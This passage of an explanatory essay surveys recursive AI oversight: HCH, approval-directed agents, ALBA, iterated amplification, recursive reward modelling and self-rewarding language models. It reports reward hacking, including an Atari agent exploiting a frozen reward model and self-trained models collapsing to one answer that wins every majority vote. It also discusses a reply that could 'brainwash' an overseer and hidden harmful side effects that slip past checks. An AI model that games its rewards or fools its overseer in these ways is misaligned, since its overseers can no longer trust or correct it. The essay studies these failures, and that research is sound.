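This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. For example, if the payoffs are 0.2 and 0.9, it is 0.85. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability exceeds one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is "yes". It never has to simulate the world, which may contain other agents like itself. If there are more than two actions, the agent compares them one after another and keeps the best so far.

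If we replace the payoffs with Hugh's ratings, this becomes an approval-directed agent whose overseer consults copies of it. If we model Hugh as a program that always finishes and limit the copies to a finite list of replies, the theorem guarantees at least one consistent set of ratings, however circular his questions are.

The regress can have more than one answer. Fallenstein and colleagues also show that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is an oracle that makes the agents play it. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only his own choice. For example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and both arrangements are stable, so there is an oracle for each. Copies whose overseer rewards them for agreeing with each other also have more than one stable arrangement, each with its own oracle.

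Finding one of these oracles is a separate problem. If there are only n questions for the oracle and answering any of them requires at most B further calls, the paper shows how to construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria provide suitable answers. Three questions with two calls each would need 15 players. Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can then find these answers, although such algorithms can be slow. In the infinite case, the existence proof gives no such procedure. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the theory with limit-computable strategies, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually becomes right, although in general nobody watching the guesses can tell when that has happened.

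### When longer chains settle on a solution

Even if the ratings converge as the chain gets longer, the limit may not be a solution. Economists met a similar difficulty in a regress about decision-making. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives the example of someone who can take $100 or a sum that depends on a complicated formula. The sum might be nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. He could just choose, try to do the calculation, buy a book of algorithms to help him decide how to do it, and so on.

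Each way of improving the decision is a new option, and the decision maker may be unsure about its merits too. Lipman looks for a set of options that already includes every way of resolving the uncertainty about the options in it. He tries to reach this fixed point by adding one level of options at a time. In general, even infinitely many levels aren't enough, because they make possible a new procedure that uses one calculation from every level and doesn't belong to any of them.

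Lipman's solution is to add more levels after the infinitely many he already has. He proves that a long enough sequence always reaches a fixed point if there is some cap, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of their uncertainty a person can learn about from one calculation. Without a cap, there is no fixed point. The ordinary infinite sequence is enough if each calculation has finitely many possible results and resolves finitely many uncertainties, and there is a limit on how many steps a procedure can take.

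Something similar can go wrong with ratings. Suppose that Hugh is a little more optimistic than his helper, so he moves halfway from the copy's rating towards 1. He also distrusts certainty, so if the copy rates an action 1, he rates it 0. Starting from 0, his ratings go 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. But 1 isn't a fixed point, because he answers it with 0, and he has no other fixed point. Rounding to two decimal places doesn't help, because he then reaches 1.00 on the seventh round, drops to 0 on the eighth and starts again.

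Lipman's method of continuing past infinity would fail here for the same reason. It works for his problem because options are only added, and the cap limits how much information any one procedure can use, so after enough levels there are no procedures left to add. Hugh's ratings don't accumulate this way, because they can go down as well as up.

A strict enough limit on how much the copies can influence Hugh guarantees convergence. Suppose that whenever two tables of ratings his helpers might act on differ by at most d in every entry, Hugh's own two resulting tables differ by at most cd in every entry, where c is a fixed number less than 1. T is then a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem there is exactly one solution, which repeated application of T approaches from any starting point. After n rounds, the largest error is at most cⁿ times the largest error at the start.

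For the averaging overseer, c is one half. If he starts from 0, his rating is within 0.001 of the solution after ten rounds. An overseer with c = 0.9 might need 44 rounds to reduce an error of 1 to less than 0.01. The theorem applies even if every consultation leads to further consultations, because each step down the chain has less influence on the original rating.

An agent that always takes the highest-rated option makes this condition very hard to meet, since the smallest change in its ratings can reverse its reply. We could soften the choice. Suppose that the agent answers "yes" with probability

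1/(1 + e^(-βd)),

where d is the rating of "yes" minus the rating of "no", and β is a number that determines how sharply the agent chooses. Consider the Hugh who checks a reply by seeing whether a fresh instance agrees with it. If β is less than 2, T is a contraction and there is one solution. If β is more than 2, there are three solutions, in which the copies mostly say "yes", mostly say "no" or are evenly split.

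A unique solution has serious drawbacks in this case. With β just below 2, the agent would choose the worse reply about 12% of the time even if Hugh rated one reply 1 and the other 0. The unique solution is also the even split, in which his helpers answer every question at random, with either answer equally likely.

### Questions that get smaller

Hugh can get a unique solution without softening the agent's choices if he makes sure his chain of questions eventually ends. Richard Kennaway questioned Christiano about this in a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH*. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy must do the same, and so must the next copy. If he responds without asking, he never uses the machine. If the chain does stop at some copy, what makes that copy behave differently from the one above it, and does it know where it is in the chain?

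Another commenter, Vaniver, answered that the question changes from one copy to the next. If Hugh passes on his question unaltered, he builds an infinite tower of copies that never does any work. But he can answer the questions he finds easy and split the others into parts. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it from lemmas A, B and C, and send each lemma to a separate copy. The copy with A might need three smaller lemmas, and the copy given the first of those might simply prove it. Each copy then returns its proof to whoever asked for it.

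Vaniver also suggested including the history of a question with the question itself. A copy that receives a question about A, and can see that A depends on B, B on C and C on A, will know that it is going in a circle. It can reply that it doesn't know how to make progress. Kennaway restated the rule more strictly: Hugh should ask the machine only questions that are smaller than his own "in some well-ordered sense", and do the rest himself. (He doubted that this would gain Hugh anything except speed.)

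This rule makes the questions well-founded, so the ratings follow by induction. Hugh rates the base cases without help, so his copies can't change those ratings. If a question leads only to base cases, the copies' replies to those base cases are already settled, so Hugh's rating of the question is settled too. The same argument applies to the next set of questions, and to every question finitely many steps above the base cases. Repeated consultation also reaches exactly these ratings. If a question is at most five steps above the base cases, its rating is correct after six rounds and never changes again, whatever table the process started with.

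Two conditions are easy to miss. Ties need a fixed rule, because a copy could give either of two equally rated replies, and Hugh's next rating might depend on which he heard. His questions also have to get smaller whatever the copies reply. If one odd answer would lead him back to an earlier question, there may be an extra solution in which the copies give that answer.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* contains a worked example of such a strategy. The overseer wants to know whether a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, will accept or reject its input. If the machine has already stopped, he reads off the result. Otherwise, he works out one step himself and asks the model what the machine will do from there. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left, and it works because these machines always stop.

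If the machine ran forever, his questions would never reach a base case. A model could then consistently answer "accept" for every state, or "reject" for every state. In a follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, the overseer counts in the other direction. He asks what state the machine is in after step i, and answers by asking about step i - 1 and working out one more step. He already knows the state at step 0, so these questions always reach a base case, even if the machine never stops. Both overseers do the same small piece of work at each step, so the difference comes only from how they phrase their questions.

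It can be hard to tell whether a more flexible overseer will ever stop. In ordinary, or "weak," HCH, the copies exchange messages short enough for a person to read. In strong HCH, a message can also contain pointers, which are short labels for text of any length. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* also describes pointers to agents, which let Hugh send a follow-up question to an instance that remembers his earlier one, or return to an earlier version of that instance and ask something else. With pointers, an overseer can carry out the steps of any Turing machine, however much tape it uses. No program can determine in every case whether a Turing machine will stop, so there is no general test for whether an overseer in strong HCH is asking well-founded questions.

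Hugh could impose a limit. He attaches a number to his first question, say 10, and every copy has to attach a smaller number to any question that arises while Hugh rates its answer. When the number reaches 0, Hugh rates the answer alone. With a fixed rule for ties, there is exactly one set of ratings, whatever his habits are.

But this doesn't make the ratings right. At the bottom of the regress, Hugh reads a reply without advice. If a reply could brainwash him, he would give it a very high rating, and an agent that maximises his rating would choose it. A copy that imitated him would be safer in this respect, because Hugh is unlikely to write such a reply unprompted.

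The limit can also hide an arbitrary result. Suppose the overseer who contradicts his helper would rate an action 0.2 when he is alone. With a limit of 10 he rates it 0.2, and with a limit of 11 he rates it 0.8. He could discover the problem by comparing the two results. The overseer who repeats what he hears would give the same rating at every limit, so this comparison would not reveal that his rating came entirely from the copy at the bottom.

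## Whether training arrives at the intended ratings

Even if Hugh's habits allow exactly one set of ratings, the agent still has to learn them from examples, and when training starts, neither the agent nor Hugh knows what they are. Christiano argued in 2014 that the two would improve together, with Hugh in effect rating alone until the agent's replies became useful. In his first essay on approval-directed agents, he expected this process to converge to the limit he wanted, as long as simple overseers approve of the move to more powerful ones and can recognise real improvements.

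### What Hugh has to manage alone

Nothing improves unless Hugh can rate some actions well by himself. In the hospital example, he read six lines of code and knew what they did. If he couldn't read code at all, every rating in the chain would rest on replies from an agent that had learned from equally uninformed ratings. He also has to give little weight to the agent's replies while they are bad. An untrained agent's "yes" is no better than a coin flip, and if Hugh believes it, he adds a random rating to the training data.

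An invented example shows how much this matters. Hugh has to rate answers to one yes/no question. In a fraction h of his reviews, he can settle the question himself, perhaps because he happens to have the right document open, and he is then always correct. In the rest, he asks three copies of the agent and gives full marks to whichever answer at least two of them give. Suppose also that the agent learns to give each answer as often as Hugh's reviews favour it. If a copy is now right with probability a, the next version of the agent will be right with probability

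h + (1 - h)(3a² - 2a³),

where 3a² - 2a³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are right.

An agent that is always right is a solution for every value of h, the share of reviews Hugh can settle himself, but training doesn't always reach that solution. When h is 0, an agent that starts out right 60% of the time is right about 97% of the time after five rounds, while one that starts at 40% falls to about 3%. When h is 5%, an agent that starts below about 44% ends up near 6%. When h is above one ninth, the bad solutions disappear, and the agent becomes reliable from any starting point. When h is 20%, even an agent that is always wrong at first is right more than 99% of the time within ten rounds.

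An agent that always gives the highest-rated answer, as Christiano proposed, is harder to correct. If every copy starts out wrong and Hugh settles 20% of reviews himself, the wrong answer gets the top rating in the other 80%, so the agent keeps giving it. The correct answer would be rated higher overall only if Hugh settled more than half of the reviews himself.

All of this assumes that the question keeps being reviewed. Nobody at the hospital would normally ask the agent which six lines of code restore a cancelled booking, but Hugh asked it at the third level of his review. If training rarely covers such questions, the answers deep in the chain remain guesses, and the ratings that depend on them are less accurate. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) says that success requires training on every kind of question that comes up along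 the way, as well as the kinds people care about.

### A chain that starts with a person

In the 2014 post, one agent both learns from Hugh and advises him, so a bad habit can persist by influencing his ratings. A staged chain avoids this by letting Hugh consult only agents that have finished training. He trains the first agent without help, uses it to help him train another, and so on. His ratings at each stage depend only on earlier agents and, ultimately, on what he could do alone, so the process doesn't need to reach a fixed point. However, he has to repeat the training at every stage, and a finished agent keeps whatever faults it has.

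Christiano's 2016 proposal, ALBA, is an explicit version of the staged chain. It uses two sequences of agents. Those in sequence A are fast enough for everyday use. Those in sequence B are slower and more capable, and they oversee the next agent in sequence A. The chain starts with B₀, which is Hugh:

- Hugh oversees the training of A₁.
- B₁, which combines many calls to A₁, oversees the training of A₂.
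- B₂, which combines many calls to A₂, oversees the training of A₃, and so on.

Christiano later called the step from A₁ to B₁ amplification and the step from B₁ to A₂ distillation. Each agent in sequence A also has a capability limit, which rises from stage to stage but must stay below the overseer's capability.

The argument that every agent in the chain stays aligned with Hugh, meaning that it tries to do what he wants, depends on two claims. According to the Bootstrapping Lemma, if Aₙ is aligned, then many calls to it can form a system Bₙ that is also aligned and whose capability exceeds the limit for Aₙ₊₁. According to the Oversight Lemma, if Bₙ is aligned and more capable than Aₙ₊₁, then training under Bₙ makes Aₙ₊₁ aligned. The argument starts with Hugh, who is aligned with himself, so A₁ is aligned by the Oversight Lemma and B₁ is aligned by the Bootstrapping Lemma. Repeating these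 two steps extends the conclusion to each later agent in the chain.

Christiano considered oversight the weakest step, because an agent may notice something that its overseer missed. A grandmaster reviewing a club player's game may overlook a trap that the club player spent an hour preparing. Being more capable overall is therefore not enough for the Oversight Lemma, because the overseer also has to know whatever the agent knew when it chose the particular action.

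The Bootstrapping Lemma relies on a notion of "aligned" that may become unclear as capability grows. A₁ might do what Hugh wants in every situation he can imagine. But a system a thousand times as capable could bring about situations he has never imagined and has no settled wishes about, so it is unclear what it would mean for that system to be as aligned as A₁.

If the agents imitate their overseers, the chain approximates a team of people whose size can be calculated. Suppose that at each stage a new agent learns to imitate Hugh working with two copies of the previous agent, and that his first helpers contribute nothing. The first agent then imitates one person. The second imitates Hugh with two copies of the first, or three people, and the third imitates seven. After n stages, the agent approximates a team of 2ⁿ - 1 people, which is 1,023 after ten stages. No such count is possible if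 the agents maximise ratings, because an agent might find a highly rated answer that nobody on the team would have written.

In a slide presentation, Christiano (2017) said he wanted an aligned version of whatever kind of AI turned out to work, since developers would otherwise have an incentive to skimp on alignment. He identified producing the reward function as the key challenge for reinforcement learning. He published ALBA as a short program with stand-ins for the powerful learning algorithms it would need. The general approach has survived. *why would ai companies use human level ai to do alignment* calls it "alignment bootstrapping" and describes it as central to the safety plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but doubts that companies will spend the resources on it when the time comes.

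### A working version with an artificial overseer

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification, a relative of the 2014 scheme. An overseer splits a question into smaller ones, the current agent answers those, and the overseer combines the answers. The agent then trains to give the combined answer directly. The overseer splits each question only once per round. Longer chains of reasoning build up over many rounds, because the agent has already learned to answer the smaller questions in one step.

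This is a single agent that consults itself while it learns, as in 2014, not a chain of finished agents. But it learns by copying the assisted overseer's answers instead of predicting ratings. In place of a human overseer, Christiano and colleagues wrote a fixed algorithm for splitting up the questions in each task. They also trained a second neural network to imitate this algorithm, so that they needed to run the algorithm itself much less often.

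One of the five tasks concerns a rule for reshuffling up to 64 items. The agent has to say where an item ends up after applying the rule k times. The overseer can look up the result of a single reshuffle. For ten reshuffles, it asks the agent where the item is after five, and then where an item in that position would be after five more. The agent starts out answering at random. The overseer can work out two or three reshuffles from look-ups alone, so the agent masters those first. The overseer can then use the agent's answers to work out four to seven reshuffles, then eight to fifteen, and eventually as many as 63.

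The other tasks were to evaluate a long series of variable assignments, add up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern, find the length of the shortest route through a network, and find which tree (a branching network of points) in a forest contains a given point. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network on correct answers. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm that split the questions, because learning to split a question is much easier than learning to answer it.

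Several details of the design helped training reach the right answers:

- The overseer could return a question mark when the agent's replies were inconsistent or inconclusive, so it didn't have to turn bad help into a confident answer.
- The researchers chose the training questions so that every smaller question that could arise was also reasonably likely to appear in training.
- Problems started small, and became harder only when the agent predicted at least 85% of the assisted overseer's answers correctly, not counting question marks.
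- The overseer consulted an average of the agent's recent versions, over about 1,000 training batches, instead of the latest one. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable.

In the shortest-route task, the questions don't always get smaller. To find the first stop on the shortest route from x to y, the overseer asks the agent that same question. It gets another candidate either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x. It then checks whether each candidate is next to x, and if both are, it asks the agent about distances and keeps the one closer to y. Because the overseer answers the question by asking the same question, no induction guarantees a unique set of answers. Training succeeded anyway, probably because the overseer checked each candidate against the map and the random neighbours supplied stops that the agent hadn't suggested.

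The experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn from an overseer who depends on that same agent, even though the overseer's answers change as the agent does. AlphaZero learns in a similar way, by training on the results of a search that uses its own network, but the rules of chess determine who won. In these tasks, the only standard was how the overseer split questions and combined answers.

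But the overseer was also much better than Hugh could be. It always knew a correct way to split a question, never misread a reply, and never got a look-up wrong. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world questions, or whether an agent could learn how they do it. They point out that people don't have to split questions efficiently, since the agent can still learn from ten copies that together do only slightly better than one. They also expected many important applications to train the agent on a reward from the assisted overseer, as in the 2014 proposal, but they didn't test this.

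### Earlier agents that help with the rating

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed a scheme in which the user gives ratings. In reward modelling, one program learns to predict the user's feedback, and an agent trains to get high predicted ratings. In the recursive version, the user trains a first agent, A₁, without help. A₁ then helps the user evaluate A₂'s work, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on.

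Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To rate its work unaided, the user would have to read each novel in full. Instead, an assistant summarises the plot, checks the grammar, describes how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistant for them by the same method. The scheme requires the assistant's task at every stage to be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps to rate.

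Unlike Hugh, the user rates results, such as a finished novel, and the helper is normally an earlier agent with a different job. Leike and colleagues add that in practice it may make more sense to train all the agents together, and that they could be copies of one another. The helpers would then train on the questions that actually come up. This solves the coverage problem but gives up the main safeguard of a staged chain, which is that the helpers are no longer changing.

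The user also has to think of everything that matters. If no assistant checks the novel's pacing, the next agent may pace it in any way at all. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of things to check while another looks for omissions.

Leike and colleagues also explain why feedback shouldn't stop once the ratings seem good. In an Atari experiment they describe, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on its predictions. The predicted score kept rising while the real game score plummeted, because the agent had found weaknesses in the reward model, which was frozen and could no longer be corrected by feedback. A user who keeps giving feedback has a chance to notice and fix this problem. Hugh's occasional reviews would therefore have to continue as long as the agent is learning. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes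 by one agent would grow into larger ones by the next.

### Language models that mark their own work

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), at Meta and New York University, removed people from the training process almost entirely. They began with Meta's language model Llama 2 70B and 3,200 answers that people had written. They added 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. An early version of the model had produced these scores, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as human raters had.

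After that, the model rated its own training data, with no human ratings. It wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of 5, averaging three attempts. Training made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. The improved model then wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model that had learned only from the human-based data won 9.9% of these comparisons. It won 15.4% after one round of training on its own scores and 20.4% after a second. The researchers also preferred the later models' answers in a blind test with 50 prompts. The model became a slightly better judge as well. Its ranking of two answers matched people's ranking 78.7% of the time before it trained on its own scores and 81.7% after two rounds.

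Most of the model's ability to judge, though, came from people. Without the 1,630 scoring examples, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Those examples added 13.6 percentage points, and two rounds of self-training added 3. The model's answers also more than doubled in average length, and Yuan and colleagues caution that longer answers tend to score higher. They saw little improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning, and expected the gains to level off in realistic settings.

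This method trains the model to write better answers but not to be a better judge, a weakness that *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addressed. In the new method, after judging an answer several times, the model also compared pairs of its judgements, decided which was more accurate, and trained on those decisions. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller model that already followed instructions, and used data from Yuan and colleagues to teach it to judge. To stop answers from getting longer, they chose the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the winner.

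The new method was compared with self-rewarding on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length.

| Benchmark and method | Original model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | 22.9% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding | 22.9% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | 20.6% | 23.2% | 26.3% | 28.2% | 27.3% |
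| Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding | 20.6% | 25.1% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 29.1% |

Self-rewarding had nearly stopped improving by the fourth round, while meta-rewarding was still making progress. Arena-Hard scores have a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the difference between the methods there is not very convincing.

The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker still. When GPT-4 had picked the better of two answers, the original model agreed with its choice 56.0% of the time and the final meta-rewarding model 57.4%. Chance agreement would be 50%. Agreement was higher, at 64.5%, when the meta-rewarding model picked its own best and worst answers and GPT-4 checked them, but the self-rewarding model reached 64.4% on the same test without the extra training. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last.

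The model got worse at comparing its own judgements during training. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63.0% of the time before the first round and 97.7% of the time after it, almost regardless of their content. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which made good answers harder to tell from bad ones. The researchers trained the model's judging only in the first two rounds.

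This is close to one of the empty solutions that Hugh could arrive at. A judge that gives high scores satisfies a checker that is biased towards high scores, whatever the quality of the answers. In Hugh's case, any answer in the chain can be randomly selected, and a person then has to rate it. In meta-rewarding, the same model answers, judges the answers and judges the judgements, so if it becomes biased towards high scores, the loop has no other rater to correct it.

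### When longer training makes things worse

Researchers have since trained models for longer on mathematics problems, where they can easily tell whether a model is improving because they know the correct answers, which they keep from the model. Mathematics also gives a model a simple way to mark its own work: it answers a problem many times and treats its most common answer as correct.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used this method. Accuracy on separate test problems rose and then collapsed. At about the same time, the reward the model gave itself jumped. The model had learned to produce essentially random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. If all the copies give that answer, it wins every vote and earns the full reward.

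In the invented example with three copies, this corresponds to h = 0, where Hugh never settles a question himself. Training then reinforces whichever answer most copies give. This helps at first, because a fairly good model's most common answer is often correct. But a model can also match the majority every time by giving the same answer to every problem, which is much easier to learn than mathematics.

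*Co-rewarding* (2025) compared three kinds of self-reward before and after such a collapse: majority voting and two rewards for the model's confidence, each measured differently. Models trained with each of the three scored much lower on four mathematics benchmarks after the collapse. With the confidence rewards, the model began to repeat itself, including on programming and general knowledge tests. Majority voting did little damage outside mathematics. The model had learned to put a consistent but wrong answer in the final answer box, while the reasoning before it stayed mostly orderly.

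Rewarding confidence is risky because it can reinforce a model's mistakes. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which offers theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding, studies a version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. In the simplest case, where training matches these rewards exactly and one for one, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If three answers start at 60%, 30% and 10%, they go to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and after another round to 94%, 6% and less than 0.1%. This helps if the first answer is correct, but if the second is correct, the model becomes steadily more certain of a mistake.

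A more careful judge might do better. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of a mathematical argument instead of the whole answer, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly at mathematics. This is closer to Christiano's idea of approving small actions one at a time, but the model is still judging its own work. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that language models acting as judges tend to favour models similar to themselves, of which a copy is the extreme case.

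Slowing the process down also helps. *M-GRPO* (2025) found that self-rewarding methods with promising reported early gains in mathematics collapsed when training went on for long enough. Its remedy is to set the training target with a second copy of the model that changes only slowly. This made training more stable and, by the paper's own figures, improved results on several reasoning benchmarks. Christiano and colleagues averaged their agent's recent versions in 2018 for much the same reason. But a slower copy has no extra information about which answers are correct. In the 2018 experiments, that information came from look-ups that were always right, and in Christiano's original proposal it would have to come from Hugh.

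## Whether help from copies improves a judgement

Suppose that training goes perfectly, so the agent predicts Hugh's ratings exactly and every copy gives him the reply he would rate highest. The ratings could still be poor. An overseer who averages his own view with his helper's rating ends up exactly where he started, so consistent ratings are worth having only if consultation teaches Hugh something. The argument that it does has four premises:

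1. Judging a proposed action is easier than finding it.
2. When a judgement is too hard for Hugh, he can split it into easier questions.
3. An instance of the agent can answer those questions.
4. Hugh can combine the answers into a rating.

All four hold when Hugh checks a formal proof. Suppose the agent submits a proof of 1,000 lines, in which each line lists the earlier lines it follows from. Checking the proof takes no ingenuity, though finding it may have taken a great deal, and Hugh can check it without knowing why it works. He asks 1,000 instances one question each, such as whether line 57 follows from lines 12 and 40. An instance needs only those three lines and the rules of logic. Hugh reads the last line to make sure it is the theorem he wanted, and accepts the proof if every instance says yes.

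Now suppose the agent proposes a bridge. Its argument that the bridge won't shake itself apart relies on eigenvalues, a concept from linear algebra, which neither Hugh nor his copies have studied. Hugh asks a copy what an eigenvalue is. The answer involves matrices, so he asks about those, and the next answer involves vectors and bases. Linear algebra takes people weeks or months to learn because each idea makes sense only alongside the others. Splitting the question into shorter ones doesn't make it easier, because a copy needs to know much of the subject to answer even a small part, and Hugh needs to know much of it to tell a good answer from a bad one.

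Most of the decisions Hugh would want help with fall between the proof and the bridge. People who disagree about his prospects mostly disagree about whether a typical hard decision is more like the proof or the bridge.

### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Many everyday examples support the premise that judging is easier than finding. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that people can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. A programmer who is told that a certain line fails on a certain input can check this much faster than she could have found the bug. Computer scientists also believe that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

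Judging work is not always easier than doing it. It is easier to sign your name than to work out whether a scribble is your signature, and easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption. Leike doesn't think such cases matter much for the work he has in mind, including AI safety research. He is less sure about economic policy, where he doubts that anyone has a good system for telling which policies are good.

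Most of the favourable examples involve recognising something, such as a win, a good phone, or a bug that someone else has found, but Hugh often has to establish that something is absent. He can confirm a bug in the hospital's software in minutes if an instance shows it to him, but he learns something from a report of no bugs only if the instance would have found one. Leike's claim that code is easier to evaluate than to write depends on the same condition, since it assumes an assistant that is perfect at finding bugs.

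Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, raised a similar problem in a 2018 exchange with Christiano. Suppose you ask an AI for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. You can test the program on a thousand scrambled cubes and count its moves. It is much harder to check that the program does nothing else that is harmful, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem, where X is the task you asked for.

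Christiano agreed that this was a serious difficulty. He proposed using an overseer smarter than the agent, with some insight into how the agent reached its decision, who could recognise the harmful side effect. He also wanted ways to identify situations in which an agent was especially likely to behave badly. He said that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. But the smarter overseer is supposed to be Hugh with his copies. In hard cases, the premise that judging is easier is therefore true only if the copies already help, so it can't support the rest of the argument.

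There is some experimental evidence that help from copies can improve a judgement. In a study that Leike describes, people looked for flaws in summaries, and some also read critiques written by a language model. The summaries came from an AI, from people, or from people who had deliberately added a subtle flaw. Readers with critiques found more flaws in all three kinds. Leike called the effect fairly subtle at that stage, and acknowledged that the deliberate flaws may not have been very hard to find. A critique helps most with the easier half of Hugh's problem, because the reader only has to confirm the flaws it mentions.

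To measure this kind of help on tasks that people can't judge alone, Leike recommends taking an AI's answer to a real question and making it worse in a known way. Each evaluator sees either the original or the damaged version, and some have an assistant. If the assistant is useful, the evaluators who have one will find the planted flaw more often. But the planted flaws have to resemble natural ones. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that an assistant might detect signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to prevent.

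Leike sorts tasks into levels according to how much help people need to judge them. At level 1, a person can judge the work alone. At level 2, she needs an assistant that does only level 1 tasks, and at level 3 she needs a level 2 assistant. If a person can confirm each bug that an assistant reports, then finding bugs is a level 1 task and writing the software is a level 2 task. But some bugs can only be demonstrated with a complicated test, and she may need another assistant to check the test.

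Leike thinks Level 2 would already be very useful. It would cover all safety research that has no flaw a person could confirm once it was pointed out. Research can meet this standard and still be wrong, if it has a flaw that people wouldn't recognise even when shown it. Leike also doesn't know how people would work out which level a task belongs to, and without knowing the level they can't tell when to trust the assistant.

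### Splitting the work

One defence of the idea that Hugh can split hard judgements uses the example of someone deciding where to buy a house. With unlimited time, she would visit every neighbourhood in every city she liked and assess its safety, prices, walkability and so on. With many clones, she could send one to assess each feature of each neighbourhood. Other clones would combine these reports into a verdict on each neighbourhood, and others would compare neighbourhoods two at a time until one was left. Assessing 10 features of 30 neighbourhoods in each of 200 cities would take 60,000 reports, but no clone would need more than a few days.

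House-hunting splits well because the price of a house in one city has nothing to do with how safe the streets are in another. Many jobs are not like this. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows how badly people divide up intellectual work. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy, in which everyone thinks briefly and delegates the rest. (He labelled the piece a rant, and warned that his considered view was kinder.)

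Wentworth relied mainly on this everyday experience of real companies, and thought the results of an experiment by the research organisation Ought were just what that experience would lead people to expect. Participants received a hard programming puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems. The first worked on it for a few minutes, wrote notes in a shared document and passed it to the next, who did the same. According to a participant Wentworth spoke to, people spent most of their time trying to understand the notes, kept repeating earlier work and made little cumulative progress. Eventually someone, usually the same person each time, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in one turn. Wentworth said this account basically matched Ought's own write-up.

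The result is evidence against the hope that people can easily hand over half-finished thoughts. It is weaker evidence about Hugh, because the participants worked one after another and each had only a few minutes. Nobody chose a smaller question, waited for the answer and then continued with the original problem.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted much of this before anyone played. He expected the relay to take more than 50 times as long as a single person on one of the harder puzzles, or over 250 hours of work by 1,500 people, if they could solve it at all. He suspected they would need someone who could solve the whole puzzle in ten minutes. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible. Looking back, he said he would have been significantly more optimistic if each person had had half an hour.

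A business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract have a similar difficulty. The owner knows what he wants and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects them to produce a worse contract than an owner who was also a lawyer. He sees no good general solution, though businesses have had centuries and a strong financial motive to find one. Shah replied that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert. Shah said this is impractical in ordinary life, but that a huge team of copies of the owner might achieve the equivalent. Wentworth saw no reason to expect that, since nobody in the team would study law for a year.

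A hardware engineer who joined the discussion described why splitting up the work had failed on his projects. Ten people could design a better device than any one of them, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until they all understood most of the job. He thought the project would have collapsed if he had replaced the ten with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time. A problem with a chip sometimes disappeared once somebody realised that the customer needed something slightly different. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, which an instance that received only the question about the laser would never have considered.

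But copies differ from employees in ways that could help. The researcher Wei Dai pointed out that, according to economic theories, many of the inefficiencies of firms and markets come from people's conflicting interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

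Another participant supported him with an example from the pandemic. His household had spent hours each week negotiating which outings were acceptable, until they agreed that anyone could go anywhere if they paid $1 per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of infection. The housemates trusted each other completely to report their risks, but they still needed a price to know how much an outing would cost the others. Wei Dai accepted this but noted that working out such costs matters less when the labour is free.

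I think Shah's best argument was that a company has to teach its procedures to every employee, whereas a developer can teach them to one model and then run as many copies as necessary. The copies could therefore follow far more elaborate procedures than any company could teach its employees. Wentworth agreed but said that if so much depends on this, researchers should be testing such procedures on people now. He was unimpressed by the number of copies alone, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

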